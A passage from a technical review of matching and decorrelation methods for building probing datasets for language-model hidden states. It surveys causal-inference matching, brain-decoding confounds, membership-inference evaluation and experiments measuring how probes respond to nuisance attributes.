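4. For the center of each cluster, find up to ten nearest papers in the other group within a cosine distance of 0.23. The same 2018 paper can serve several clusters.
5. Subtract each 2017 paper's review score from the average score of its matches, and average these differences.

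To test the matches, three of the researchers compared each of 100 titles from 2017 with three titles from 2018. One came from the new method, one from stratified propensity scores and one from a random draw, and the researchers did not know which was which. They preferred the new method's match 70% of the time, the propensity-score match 17% and the random one 13%. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.56 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

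The alternatives were weak, however. Stratified propensity score matching sorts papers into groups with similar scores and treats all papers in a group as comparable. A classifier could identify a paper's year from its embedding only 62% of the time, so about 95% of the papers had scores between 0.4 and 0.6 and fell into the same group. A match from that group is almost random. The judges therefore chose between one deliberate match and two nearly random ones, and they could pick the most similar title even if none was close.

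Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many matches were less similar than they wanted. They had set the caliper at the smallest value that gave every 2017 paper at least one match, so the papers hardest to match determined the limit for all the others. Someone building a probing dataset could choose a tighter caliper and discard the papers left without a match.

On ICLR's ten-point scale, the unadjusted difference between the years was −0.25, with lower scores when reviewers could not see the authors' names. Matching changed the difference to −0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to −0.05, while stratified propensity scores gave −0.26. The change from matching is statistically significant, but it can't show that the matched estimate is more accurate, because the true effect is unknown. The quality and novelty of the papers may also have differed between the years, and Zhang and colleagues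 note that the embeddings don't necessarily capture either.

A planned check of balance on authors' keywords was impossible because authors chose from 15 general keywords in 2017 but used 1,748 more specific ones in 2018. The matches also relied heavily on a few papers, and one 2018 paper on optimization was matched to 55 papers from 2017. A text reused this often would be a poor basis for comparison in a probing dataset, because a probe could learn its peculiarities as a sign of its class.

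The embeddings contained little information about the year of submission, which made close matches possible. Embeddings contain much more information about sentiment, and Neubrander and colleagues showed that overlap disappears when a representation encodes the label.

### Two applications from 2026

In *Causal Language in Post Titles Shapes Deeper Topological Structures of Online Conversations*, Shi and Morstatter (2026) combined exact matching with embeddings to test whether Reddit posts with causal language in the title, such as "because" or "lead to", start longer discussions. A classifier labeled 324,161 titles as causal and 15.8 million as non-causal. For each causal title, they considered only non-causal titles from the same community and month that expressed the same emotion, and chose the one whose Sentence-BERT embedding had the highest cosine similarity to that of the causal title.

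This is close to what a probing dataset needs, because the treatment is a property of the text. Every causal title got a match, with an average similarity of 0.92. For 50 causal titles, people judged whether the match or a randomly chosen non-causal title was closer in meaning, and the majority chose the match in 92% of cases.

The published examples are less convincing than these figures. One pair is "The oven turned off due to power flickering" and "Food processor woes". Both are about kitchen appliances, but the first is an eight-word sentence reporting an event, and the second is a three-word complaint. If such differences were common, a probe for causal language trained on these pairs could learn length or sentence structure instead. A matched title can easily be more similar than a random one without being similar enough to prevent this.

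Labeling errors are another risk. Annotators found causal language in 8% of 50 sampled titles that the classifier had labeled non-causal. The sample is small, but if that rate held for all 15.8 million, the pool of possible matches would contain more than a million causal titles. Searching for the title closest in meaning to a causal one could favor these mislabeled titles.

In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) used simulated users based on real people's Reddit posts to test whether long conversations with chatbots amplify delusion-related language. They used stratified propensity scores, with a treated group of 1,166 people who posted often in communities about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations, and 27,734 controls who posted in communities about subjects such as cooking and engineering.

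They estimated each person's propensity score from the number of posts, 74 measures of word use and a 384-dimensional embedding. They tried between three and ten strata and chose seven, which gave the best balance, then dropped one that had too few controls. The average standardized mean difference (SMD) fell from 0.30 to 0.10. Delusion-related language increased during the treated group's simulated conversations and stayed level or declined in the control group's. The overall pattern was the same without matching, though the groups differed less clearly.

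An average SMD of 0.10 meets the usual standard for a causal study, but small differences in hundreds of attributes can add up to a strong cue for a probe. Shimgekar and colleagues also trained a classifier on the same type of embedding to distinguish posts from the two sets of communities, with a balanced accuracy of 93%. The classifier used individual posts rather than matched users, so its accuracy doesn't measure balance after matching, but it shows how strongly people's posts can reveal their group.

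Stratification also produces groups instead of pairs, so readers cannot compare a treated user's posts with those of a designated match. This removes one of the main attractions of matching on text.

### What readers can miss

The raters in the news experiment judged whether two articles covered the same story, because Mozer and colleagues wanted to hold the story fixed. A pair rated 10 could still differ in length, tone, negation or reading level. For example, if every CNN article began with the network's name and no Fox article did, raters could still give every pair a 10, but a classifier could identify the source from the first word alone.

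Mozer and colleagues compared articles on the same story from 13 news sources. They matched on nouns and verbs only, so that they would not match on the political slant they wanted to measure. After matching, readers still found some sources more favorable to Democrats or Republicans than others, and most of the original differences remained. In a probing dataset with another target concept, slant would be an unbalanced nuisance variable.

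Readers also see one pair at a time, so they can miss imbalances across the whole dataset. If the positive text is slightly longer than the negative one in most pairs, the difference may look trivial in each pair but still help a probe tell the two classes apart. Researchers can look for such patterns by training a classifier on the matched texts.

Conversely, poor ratings don't prove that the groups are unbalanced. Many of the low-rated pairs in the experiment were matched on propensity scores, and as Wan argued, the differences within such pairs can cancel out over a whole dataset. Reading pairs is most useful for checking whether a representation captures the property the researcher intends, and for noticing nuisances that nobody thought to measure.

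### Evaluating again for each kind of text

Mozer and colleagues advise researchers to try several representations and distances on their own documents and compare the matches, rather than use cosine distance on word counts for every purpose. If the methods largely agree, further evaluation may be unnecessary. Otherwise, they recommend having people rate a sample of pairs, with instructions that focus on the property to be matched. Mozer and colleagues particularly recommend a new evaluation when that property is style or tone instead of content. If the property can be measured directly, they recommend checking its balance.

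In their second application, they studied whether a heart ultrasound affected the survival of 2,401 intensive-care patients with sepsis, and matched patients partly on nurses' notes. These notes required a different evaluation because ordinary raters could not judge whether two notes described similar patients. Medical professionals helped map the notes to clinical concepts, and the researchers scored each pair by the share of concepts the two notes had in common. Cosine distance on word counts did best again.

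The researchers also checked whether matching balanced named attributes, which is closer to what a probing dataset requires. Before matching, the notes of 10% of treated patients and 28% of controls mentioned Lasix, a drug for heart failure. Matching on propensity scores based only on numerical records barely reduced this gap. Choosing the patient with the most similar notes among those with similar propensity scores reduced it considerably, although the researchers had not matched on the drug itself.

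In a later study of similar hospital data, *Leveraging text data for causal inference using electronic health records*, Mozer, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) compared word counts with a newer representation, embeddings from ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on medical notes. They found word counts better suited to capturing the relevant clinical terms. However, they averaged the embeddings of all the words in a document, so the result may not apply to models that embed a whole document at once.

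Human raters disagree too much about some properties to check whether documents match on them. Experienced doctors can disagree about the same X-ray, and readers may disagree just as much about whether two texts are equally sarcastic or plausible. Matching might still work in such cases, but as Mozer and colleagues point out, ratings could not confirm it.

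## Matched data in brain decoding and other classification studies

Researchers who train or test classifiers on matched data have run into problems that don't arise when the goal is to estimate an average effect. Much of this work comes from neuroscience. In *brain decoding*, researchers train a classifier to predict something about a person, or about what the person is seeing, from a brain scan. The classifier closely resembles a probe, with the scan in place of the hidden state.

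### Subsampling to balance brain size

Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2019), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted the gender of 217 people from structural brain scans. Men have larger brains on average, and the researchers wanted to know whether the scans also contained local differences between the sexes. Brain size was therefore a strong confound. A classifier given only brain size scored about 0.8, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

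Snoek and colleagues' first remedy was to drop people until the correlation between gender and brain size was no longer statistically significant. This tends to keep men with relatively small brains and women with relatively large ones. It left 117 people for the analysis of gray matter and 131 for white matter. They expected accuracy to fall, because the classifier had lost a useful cue and much of its data, but in many of the analyses accuracy stayed about the same or rose.

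To find out why, they simulated 1,000 datasets with a single feature and examined the one in which subsampling raised accuracy most, from 59% to 80%. The classifier misclassified 20% of the retained cases and 75% of the rejected ones. The retained people were also easier to classify in the real scans. Snoek and colleagues conclude that subsampling tends to remove hard cases and so inflates accuracy, and they advise against it.

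The same pattern can also arise without any error in the estimate. Suppose a probe trained on the 1,000 invented reviews relies on a feature that rises by 1 with a negative opinion and falls by 1 with a negation. The feature equals 1 for negative reviews without a negation, −1 for positive reviews with one, and 0 for the rest. In the full dataset, the best cutoff on this feature labels 72% of the reviews correctly. In the 672 reviews left after exact matching on negation, the best cutoff labels 82% correctly, because the negative class no longer has the extra negations that canceled out part of the signal. This new cutoff mislabels about 18% of the retained reviews and 80% of the discarded ones, although the matching used only the label and the negation, not the feature.

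The 82% accuracy applies to reviews in which negation and sentiment are unrelated. On the original 1,000 reviews, the same cutoff would be right only 62% of the time. Snoek and colleagues similarly note that the retained sample no longer represents the population. The 82% figure is the relevant one for someone asking whether hidden states contain sentiment apart from negation, but someone who plans to use the probe on ordinary reviews needs the 62% figure.

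### Regressing out the nuisance

The second remedy kept all 217 people. For each point in the scan, Snoek and colleagues predicted the value x from brain size c with a linear regression, and subtracted the prediction:

x_corrected = x − (a + b·c)

They evaluated the classifiers by *cross-validation*, which divides a dataset into parts called folds and tests on each fold in turn after training on the others. When they estimated a and b on the whole dataset before dividing it, accuracy fell significantly below chance in all the white-matter analyses and some of the gray-matter ones.

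This can happen in the extreme case where the nuisance coincides with the label. After the regression, both classes have exactly the same mean on every feature across the whole dataset. Suppose the data are divided into ten equal folds, and in the nine training folds the positive examples happen to average 0.1 higher on some feature. In the tenth fold they must average 0.9 lower for the overall difference to be zero. The classifier therefore learns that high values indicate a positive example, when in the test fold they indicate a negative one.

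A nuisance variable that only correlates with the label produces a weaker version of the same effect. In simulated data with no real signal, accuracy dropped further below 50% as this correlation and the number of features increased. It reached 0% with a perfect correlation and 1,000 features.

The solution is to estimate a and b on the training folds alone and apply them to the test fold. This brought accuracy back to chance in the simulation. On the real scans, accuracy was above chance but lower than without any correction, as one would expect after removing a useful cue. Snoek and colleagues recommend this method over the others they tested, although they note that a linear regression does not remove nonlinear effects of brain size. Likewise, a researcher who uses LEACE to erase a nuisance variable from hidden states should fit it on the training texts only.

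### Why both members of a pair belong in the same fold

Matching also balances the dataset as a whole, but that balance can be lost when the researcher divides the data. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *The Same Analysis Approach* with a very small experiment. A person sees two conditions, A and B, in each of four runs. The order is balanced, so each condition comes first twice. Suppose the conditions have no effect, but the brain signal is 10 in the first trial of every run and 20 in the second.

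| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, signal 10 | A | A | B | B |
| Second trial, signal 20 | B | B | A | A |

Both conditions average 15, so a t-test correctly finds no difference. But when the researcher holds out run 4, the remaining A trials average 13.3 and the B trials 16.7. The classifier learns that a higher signal means B, so it gets both trials in run 4 wrong. The same thing happens whichever run the researcher holds out, so the accuracy is 0%.

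A matched pair of texts can cause the same problem. Take two reviews of the same toaster, one with the label +1 and the other with the label −1. Let u be the part of the hidden state that comes from the product and v the part that comes from the opinion:

h₁ = u + v  and  h₂ = u − v

After one step of training from zero, the weights of a linear probe without a constant are proportional to the sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label. If h₁ is the only training example, the weights are u + v, and the score of h₂ is

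(u + v)·(u − v) = |u|² − |v|²

The probe assigns the label +1 to any score above zero, which is wrong for h₂. It therefore mislabels the second review whenever the product affects the hidden state more than the opinion does. If both reviews are in the training set, the weights are h₁ − h₂ = 2v, and the product's effect cancels out. If both are in the test set, anything the probe has learned about toasters changes their scores equally, so it can't help separate the two reviews.

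Other training texts help only if they carry information about the label. With m training texts, including h₁, that share the same v but otherwise have nothing in common, the score of h₂ becomes |u|² − m|v|². If the opinion signal is strong and consistent, m|v|² soon exceeds the toaster's contribution, |u|², as m grows. If v is zero, because the model doesn't represent the concept, the probe is wrong however many texts there are. Görgen and colleagues likewise warn that more data doesn't fix the problem. Splitting pairs can therefore make a weakly represented concept look absent, or produce an accuracy well below 50%.

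Random assignment to folds splits most pairs. With ten folds, about 90% of test texts would have their partner in the training set. Görgen and colleagues mention patients and their matched controls as a case where this can happen. In their example, the remedy is to hold out two runs with opposite orders, which gives exactly 50% accuracy. For a probing dataset, the remedy is to keep each pair in one fold. If one positive review serves as the match for three negative ones, all four belong in the same fold. Large cells from coarsened exact matching can be divided among folds, as long as each fold receives equal numbers of both classes from each cell.

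To find such errors, Görgen and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on the nuisance variable alone. In their example, a classifier that receives only the trial number gets 0% accuracy, which reveals the fault, whereas a t-test on the trial numbers would find no difference. The researcher can also run the analysis on random numbers, which should give about 50% accuracy on average. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* applied this approach to compare ways of correcting for sex and recruitment site. It tested how well the scans predicted alcohol misuse, sex and site, and how well sex and site alone predicted alcohol misuse.

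### Detecting what a language model was trained on

*Membership inference* is the task of determining whether a text was in a model's training data. Texts in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. Methods for this task are called attacks. A simple attack classifies a text as a member if the model predicts its words unusually well. To test an attack, researchers need both members and non-members, but the two groups may differ in ways other than membership.

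The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five attacks on the Pythia models, whose training data is public and comes with a separate test set from the same sources. No attack reached 0.6 except on computer code.

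Earlier work had reported AUCs above 0.7, often with non-members written after the model's training data was collected. Duan and colleagues recreated this setup with Wikipedia, using members from before March 2020 and non-member articles created in August 2023 or later. For the largest model, the AUC of the best attack rose from 0.58 to 0.80. The newer articles shared less wording with the training data, so an attack could succeed by detecting recent writing. On average, 13.9% of their seven-word sequences also occurred in the training data, compared with more than 30% for the original non-members.

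Filtering only one class can create the same problem. Duan and colleagues restricted the non-members to texts in which at most 20% of the seven-word sequences occurred in the training data. This raised the AUC of one attack on biomedical articles from 0.51 to 0.79. In a probing dataset, filtering only the positive examples for clarity or writing quality could cause a similar problem.

#### Balancing word sequences

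Eichler, Champeil and colleagues (2024), in *Nob-MIAs*, tried to build fair comparisons for models without a suitable test set. They used books from Project Gutenberg, an online library. The members were in a collection taken from the library in 2019, and the non-members were books the library added later. They kept only books published between 1850 and 1910 and removed text the library had inserted, which left 7,300 members and 2,400 non-members. A simple text classifier that did not use the language model could still separate random samples of the two groups with an AUC of 0.84.

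Their first algorithm, No-Ngram, balances the overlap with known training texts. It uses sequences of seven characters, not words.

1. Draw a random sample of members, and use the remaining members as a reference collection.
2. For each sampled member, compute the share of its sequences that occur in the reference collection.
3. Add non-members one at a time, always choosing the book that brings the distribution of this share among the non-members closest to that of the sampled members.

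Closeness here is measured by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It was 0.222 in the random samples, so at some level of overlap, the shares of members and non-members below that level differed by 22 percentage points. The algorithm reduced the distance to 0.034, but a text classifier trained on the new sets still had an AUC of 0.82. Two books can have the same overall overlap but use quite different words, and the classifier used those words to distinguish members from non-members.

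#### Selecting texts that a classifier can't separate

The second algorithm, No-Class, targets the classifier directly.

1. Train a text classifier on equal-sized random samples of members and non-members, then set those books aside.
2. For each remaining book, use the classifier to estimate the probability that it is a member.
3. From each class, keep the books with probabilities closest to 0.5.
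4. Train a new classifier on the selected books to see what differences remain.

Eichler and colleagues also made sure the selected sets contained equal numbers of correctly and incorrectly classified books of each kind. The new classifier had an AUC of 0.58, so the sets were much harder to separate but not identical.

The probability in the second step is an estimated propensity score. Propensity-score matching would pair a member and a non-member that both score 0.8, whereas No-Class discards both. In the invented reviews, after an adjustment for the unequal class sizes, long reviews with a negation score 0.77, short reviews without one score 0.29, and the other two cells score 0.5. Matching keeps 312 pairs from all four cells. Even without setting any reviews aside for training, No-Class would be left with only 112 positive reviews, all with a score of 0.5, and would lose the most common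 kinds of both negative and positive review.

Both methods also depend on how good the classifier is. Eichler and colleagues used the same type of classifier, based on counts of short sequences, to select the books and to check them, so another type might detect differences that theirs missed.

The best attack they tested combines many others. On OpenLLaMA, its AUC fell from 0.74 on random samples to 0.63 on the No-Class sets. On Pythia, its AUC barely changed, and another attack's rose from 0.54 to 0.67. Selection can therefore raise a result as well as lower it, as in the brain scans. On the random samples, the text classifier's AUC of 0.84 was higher than any attack's, so the attacks' results there were not evidence that they had detected membership.

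*Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (2022) reports a similar result for classifiers trained to detect infection from sound recordings. These classifiers predicted infection no better than self-reported symptoms did, which suggests they had largely learned to recognize the symptoms.

*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) instead uses estimated propensity scores to correct the measured result. In an experiment with artificially noisy non-members, the uncorrected AUC was too high. The corrected AUC was about 0.66, close to the 0.65 obtained with non-members from the same distribution as the members. The correction works only if members and non-members overlap, and the noise in the experiment was probably simpler than the differences between two real collections of text.

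#### Using the check on a probing dataset

A text normally contains no sign of whether it was in the training data, so a text classifier that predicts membership better than chance must be using a nuisance. Sentiment, by contrast, is expressed in the text, so a classifier should be able to predict it even from perfectly matched reviews. Running No-Class on complete reviews would therefore select the lukewarm and ambiguous ones.

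The check is still useful if the classifier receives only nuisance attributes, or text with the sentiment words masked. The researcher should train a new classifier after matching, because the one used for selection gives uncertain predictions on the selected texts by design. Pairs must also stay together in this check, because splitting them between folds can push the score below 50% and hide a real imbalance that would otherwise have raised it.

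### Matched test sets

Researchers can also train a classifier on ordinary data and match only the test set. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Whence Is A Model Fair?* to measure whether classifiers treat social groups fairly. They argue that a random test set can contain the same biases as the training data, so they looked for pairs of people who differ in a protected attribute, such as sex or race, but have similar propensity scores.

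In one task, Peng and colleagues used a classifier to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. In the full test set, the classifier predicted earnings above this level more often for men than for women, with a gap of 19 percentage points. In the matched 19% of the test set, the gap was zero. The gap also disappeared in the other seven comparisons, which covered further datasets and attributes. They conclude that matching identifies the people whom the classifier treats without bias.

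Peng and colleagues' matching procedure probably guarantees this result. They fitted their model to the outcome, so their propensity score is the predicted probability of a high income, whereas a conventional one would predict a person's sex from the other attributes. A man and a woman with nearly equal predicted probabilities will usually get the same decision, whether or not the probabilities are fair. The gap in true positive rates, which also depends on people's actual incomes or other outcomes, did not always shrink, and in a dataset on medical care it grew by half.

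For a probe, the equivalent mistake would be to match test texts on the probe's own score, which matching on separately measured nuisances avoids. On a test set matched on negation, a probe that relied on negation alone would perform at chance, as the negation rule did. According to Görgen and colleagues, a test needs balanced test data to be valid and balanced training data to have power.

However, a matched test set doesn't reveal every dependence on a nuisance. Klein's score s₂ mixes the concept with a nuisance, but it would still have perfect decodability on such a set.

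### What depends on small samples and noisy scans

The argument for keeping pairs together is not specific to brains, so it should hold for hidden states. The rise in accuracy after subsampling should also occur there, because in the invented reviews it results from the proportions in each cell, regardless of the number of reviews. Losing data is less serious for text because a researcher can often collect or write more positive reviews that contain a negation, whereas Snoek and colleagues could not easily scan more men with small brains.

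The below-chance results from regression depend much more on sample size. With two equally large classes and a feature with a standard deviation of 1, chance alone produces a typical difference in means of about 2/√N, which is 0.14 for 217 people and 0.02 for 10,000 texts. The gray-matter scans also had 412,473 measurements per person, about 1,900 times the number of people in the study, while a hidden state with 4,096 numbers has fewer measurements than there are texts in a dataset of 10,000. With that many texts, fitting the regression on the full dataset would still be wrong, but the error would usually be small. With a few hundred texts, it could be as serious as it was for the scans.

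Brain scans are also noisier than hidden states. Two scans of the same person differ, whereas the same text run through the same model gives essentially the same hidden state. A probe can therefore reach an accuracy close to 100%, which few brain decoders do. Matching then has hardly any difficult texts to remove, so accuracy may barely change even if the probe's scores depend on a nuisance variable.

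## Experiments on language-model probes with matched or decorrelated data

Kumar and colleagues proved in 2022 that a probe's scores can depend on a nuisance attribute even when its accuracy is close to 100%. Several experiments from 2026 measure how strong this dependence is in language models and test whether balanced training data prevent it. Klein took the most direct approach, editing a text so that only the nuisance attribute changed and recording how far the probe's score moved.

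### How Klein measured nuisance sensitivity

The study covers four pairs of a target concept and a nuisance.

| Setting | Texts | Target concept | Nuisance | Example of an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | Restaurant reviews | Sentiment about the service | Sentiment about the food | A person rewrites the comments on the food |
| BiasBios | Short biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | A language model swaps pronouns, gendered nouns and the first name |
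| Amazon-Neg | Product reviews | Negative sentiment | Negation | "doesn't work" becomes "fails" |
| Amazon-1P | Product reviews | Negative sentiment | First person | "Would recommend" becomes "I would recommend" |

Klein controlled how closely the nuisance followed the label in the training data:

ρ = P(N = 1 | C = 1) = P(N = 0 | C = 0)

C is 1 when the target concept is present, and N is 1 when the nuisance is present. Each training set had 2,000 texts, half of them positive. At ρ = 0.9, 900 positive and 100 negative texts had the nuisance. At ρ = 0.5, 500 positive and 500 negative texts had it, so the label and the nuisance were independent. Klein also trained probes at ρ = 0.7.

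The probes were trained on hidden states, averaged over each text, from seven depths of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each setting and model, Klein trained 70 standard linear probes with three methods that don't use nuisance labels: logistic regression, the difference between the class averages, and partial least squares, which first compresses the hidden state into a few directions related to the label.

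The nuisance sensitivity of a probe is

(mean change in score when only N changes) / (mean gap in score between the classes)

with the gap measured on decorrelated test data. A value of 0 means no net shift, and a value of 1 means that the edit moves the score as far as a change of class would. Positive values are shifts toward the class that had the nuisance more often in training.

Two language models checked every edit, and Klein used only those that both accepted, which ranged from 41% of the edits on CEBaB to 93% on BiasBios. Klein also made placebo edits that replaced neutral words with synonyms. These moved scores by only 1% to 6% of the gap between the classes.

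### Equally accurate probes can differ several-fold

In Klein's two-score example, s₁ = C and s₂ = C + αN both rank every positive text above every negative one when α is below 1, so measuring decodability can't show that s₂ is sensitive to the nuisance. A nuisance edit changes s₂ by α, and the gap between the classes in decorrelated data is 1, so s₂ has a nuisance sensitivity of α.

When the scores are noisy, the contaminated score can be more decodable than the clean one. Suppose α is 0.5 and both scores contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The AUC for s₁ is 0.92. The AUC for s₂ is 0.97 at ρ = 0.9, because the nuisance usually agrees with the label and widens the gap between the classes. It falls to 0.90 at ρ = 0.5, where the nuisance only adds noise. Using the nuisance therefore improves a probe's performance on correlated training data but worsens it on decorrelated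 data.

To compare equally accurate probes, Klein selected those whose AUC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01. The table gives their nuisance sensitivity after training at ρ = 0.9.

| Setting | Best AUC (Qwen, Gemma) | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | 0.966, 0.979 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| BiasBios | 0.998, 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
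| Amazon-1P | 0.993, 0.994 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Amazon-Neg | 0.992, 0.994 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

For some probes on CEBaB, rewriting only the comments on the food moved the "service" score more than 80% of the way to the other class. Only nine Qwen probes and eight Gemma probes on CEBaB met the strict standard of equivalence. On BiasBios, 65 of Qwen's 70 probes met it, but the most sensitive of these 65 was still more than four times as sensitive to gender as the least sensitive.

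More accurate probes weren't reliably less sensitive. Among reasonably accurate probes, the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings. Testing how probes responded to the target itself didn't identify the less sensitive ones either. On CEBaB, all the near-best probes showed about the full response to edits of the service comments, with values between 0.84 and 1.19, regardless of how much they responded to the food.

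The two Amazon settings use the same kind of reviews, so Klein can compare two nuisances under the same training correlation. In ordinary reviews, first-person wording is unrelated to sentiment, occurring in 66% of negative and 68% of positive reviews, while negation is strongly related to sentiment. Yet at ρ = 0.9, the median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. An attribute that is unrelated to the label in ordinary text can become a cue if the selection of texts ties it to the label. Matching also selects texts, so it makes sense to recheck attributes that were balanced beforehand.

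### Training on decorrelated data

At ρ = 0.5, the systematic effect mostly disappeared, and near-best probes had a sensitivity within 0.08 of zero on BiasBios and in both Amazon settings. Results at ρ = 0.7 were in between, and the sensitivity of Qwen's near-best probes reached 0.14 on BiasBios and 0.08 on Amazon-1P. The correlation at ρ = 0.7 is similar to the one between negation and sentiment in ordinary reviews, where near-best probes had a sensitivity to negation of at most 0.04.

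The negation results are harder to interpret than the others. After decorrelated training, negation edits still moved the scores slightly, but opposite to the direction the correlation would produce, and mostly when the edit removed a negation. Klein suggests that replacing "not good" with "bad" sharpens the opinion, so the probe may be responding to sentiment. Two other language models checked 50 of the accepted edits in each Amazon setting and flagged 12% to 22% of the negation edits as changing the opinion or a fact, or breaking the text.

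Measured decodability also fell. On CEBaB, the best AUC for Qwen was 0.966 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.924 at ρ = 0.5. Klein tested each probe at the correlation it was trained on, so only the ρ = 0.9 probe could use the food comments during the test. The lower AUC therefore doesn't show that the ρ = 0.5 probe had learned less about service.

#### What remained on CEBaB

Decorrelation worked less well on CEBaB, where Qwen's near-best probes kept a sensitivity of 0.02 to 0.28. For the median probe, scores on single reviews moved by 25% of the gap between the classes when direction is ignored, but the net change was only 7% because many changes canceled out.

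Geometry explains part of this. Let u be the average change in the hidden state when service sentiment changes, and v the average change when food sentiment changes. A difference-of-means probe trained on decorrelated data has weights w = u, so its sensitivity is

(w·v) / (w·u) = (|v| / |u|) cos θ

where θ is the angle between u and v. If the two changes are equally large, the sensitivity is simply cos θ, which is 0 only when the directions are perpendicular. On CEBaB the cosine was between 0.65 and 0.83, presumably because praise for food and praise for service have much in common. Klein found that this geometry predicted the sensitivity of difference-of-means probes with an average error of 0.11.

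Balancing cannot change the angle between u and v. This is an example of the mixed features that Puli and colleagues described. But the choice of probe matters, because a logistic regression can tilt its weights away from v if enough of u remains. On CEBaB, it was much less affected by the overlap. The logistic probe that did best on development data had a sensitivity of 0.13 for Qwen and about 0 for Gemma.

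### Erasing the nuisance from the probe's input

Klein also tested erasure, which removes the nuisance from the hidden states before training. To find the direction to project out, Klein computed the average difference between texts with and without the nuisance, separately among positive and among negative texts. The label is constant within each group, so only v remains. Computing the difference over all texts at once would mix in the concept when the data are correlated. At ρ = 0.9, 90% of the texts with the nuisance are positive and 10% of those without it are, so the average difference would be v + 0.8u, and projecting it out would remove much of the concept too.

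The table shows the sensitivity of logistic probes with and without erasure, each using the depth and settings that did best on development data. The first figure in each cell is for Qwen and the second is for Gemma.

| Setting | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.9 with erasure | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | 0.83, 0.63 | 0.34, 0.14 | 0.13, 0.00 |
| BiasBios | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.07, 0.07 | 0.00, −0.01 |
| Amazon-1P | 0.17, 0.10 | 0.07, 0.04 | 0.00, 0.00 |
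| Amazon-Neg | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 | −0.03, −0.01 |

Erasure reduced the sensitivity in every setting. The erased probe was as accurate as the ordinary one to within 0.01, except on CEBaB, where the test was inconclusive. But with the same number of training texts, decorrelated training left less sensitivity than erasure in three of the four settings. One likely reason is that at ρ = 0.9 only 100 positive texts lack the nuisance, so the estimate of v is imprecise. Combining the two methods on CEBaB reduced Qwen's sensitivity from 0.13 to 0.02.

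Erasure and decorrelation both need texts in all four combinations of label and nuisance. Erasure can still be useful when the rare combinations have too few texts to make up half of each class.

#### Choosing among trained probes

A researcher who already has many probes can also choose among them by their *conflict* scores. Klein computed this score as a probe's AUC on only those development texts in which label and nuisance disagree, such as positive service reviews that criticize the food. In the noisy example above, it is 0.92 for s₁ but 0.76 for s₂. Choosing the standard probe with the best conflict score, instead of the one with the best overall AUC, lowered the average sensitivity by 0.02 to 0.15 in the three settings where the usual choice was sensitive. AUC fell by at most 0.012. When erased probes were also available, the probe with the best conflict score was always one of them,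 and sensitivity fell by 0.04 to 0.34.

The conflict score can miss problems, because a noiseless s₂ still gets a perfect 1, but a score below 0.5 is a clear warning. Klein also trained toxicity probes on a fifth dataset, of online comments, with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance. At ρ = 0.9, all the near-best probes had conflict scores below 0.5. They tended to rank harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither group.

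### How far this is a test of matching

Klein's decorrelated training sets have the same balance as sets made by exact matching on one yes-or-no attribute, with the attribute's frequency fixed at 50%. Klein sampled texts from the four combinations of class and attribute and did not pair documents. Length, topic and every other attribute could still differ between the classes. The experiment therefore supports balancing one labeled nuisance attribute, but it does not show what happens when many are balanced at once or when texts are matched on an embedding.

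The case for preferring one matching method over another in probing still rests on theory and on results from causal studies. Neither Klein nor any of the five other 2026 studies below compares exact matching, CEM and propensity-score matching as ways to build a probe's training set, or compares matched, randomly sampled and edited training sets of equal size. Three of the studies use a form of matching, but to construct a control.

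#### Random words with the same frequency and length

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied when word categories such as animals become recognizable during a model's training. The paper probed the model's output matrix rather than its hidden states. This matrix has one row of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the model scores each possible next token by multiplying the hidden state by that token's row.

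For each of 35 categories, He and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish the category's rows from all others. A probe could succeed even if the rows carried no meaning, for instance if the animal words were unusually short or rare. They therefore built random comparison sets by replacing each category's tokens with others from the same bins of frequency, length, row size, spacing and token type. They drew 20 such sets per category at each checkpoint, and relaxed the match when a bin was empty.

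This is the same procedure as CEM, although it is not called that, and it serves a different purpose. The probe for animals could still use frequency and length, because its training data were not balanced. The random sets measured how much accuracy those attributes alone could provide. In Pythia-160M, the median accuracy rose from 50% before training to 87% at the end. By step 1,000 of 143,000, all 35 categories were easier to recognize than at least 95% of their random sets.

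A second check found that 37% of the category tokens used for testing had a variant of the same word in the training data, such as "Dog" for "dog". The matched sets had not revealed this overlap. When He and colleagues kept such variants in the same fold, the final median fell to 84%, and one category dropped to chance at every checkpoint because all of its apparent success had come from near-duplicates. Related examples therefore need to be kept in the same fold even when the data are matched on frequency and length.

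#### A contamination detector and its surface baseline

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions were in a model's training data. Researchers can look for contamination by training a probe to distinguish suspect questions from a reference set that the model has never seen. As in other membership tests, the text of the two sets may also differ in ways unrelated to whether the model has seen them. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tried to distinguish the effects of these differences from those of memorization.

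The obvious remedy is to require the probe to beat a classifier given only surface features. Braun's classifier used token embeddings, short character sequences, simple counts such as length, and word probabilities from an unrelated model. The probe's excess accuracy over this classifier would then be the evidence of contamination.

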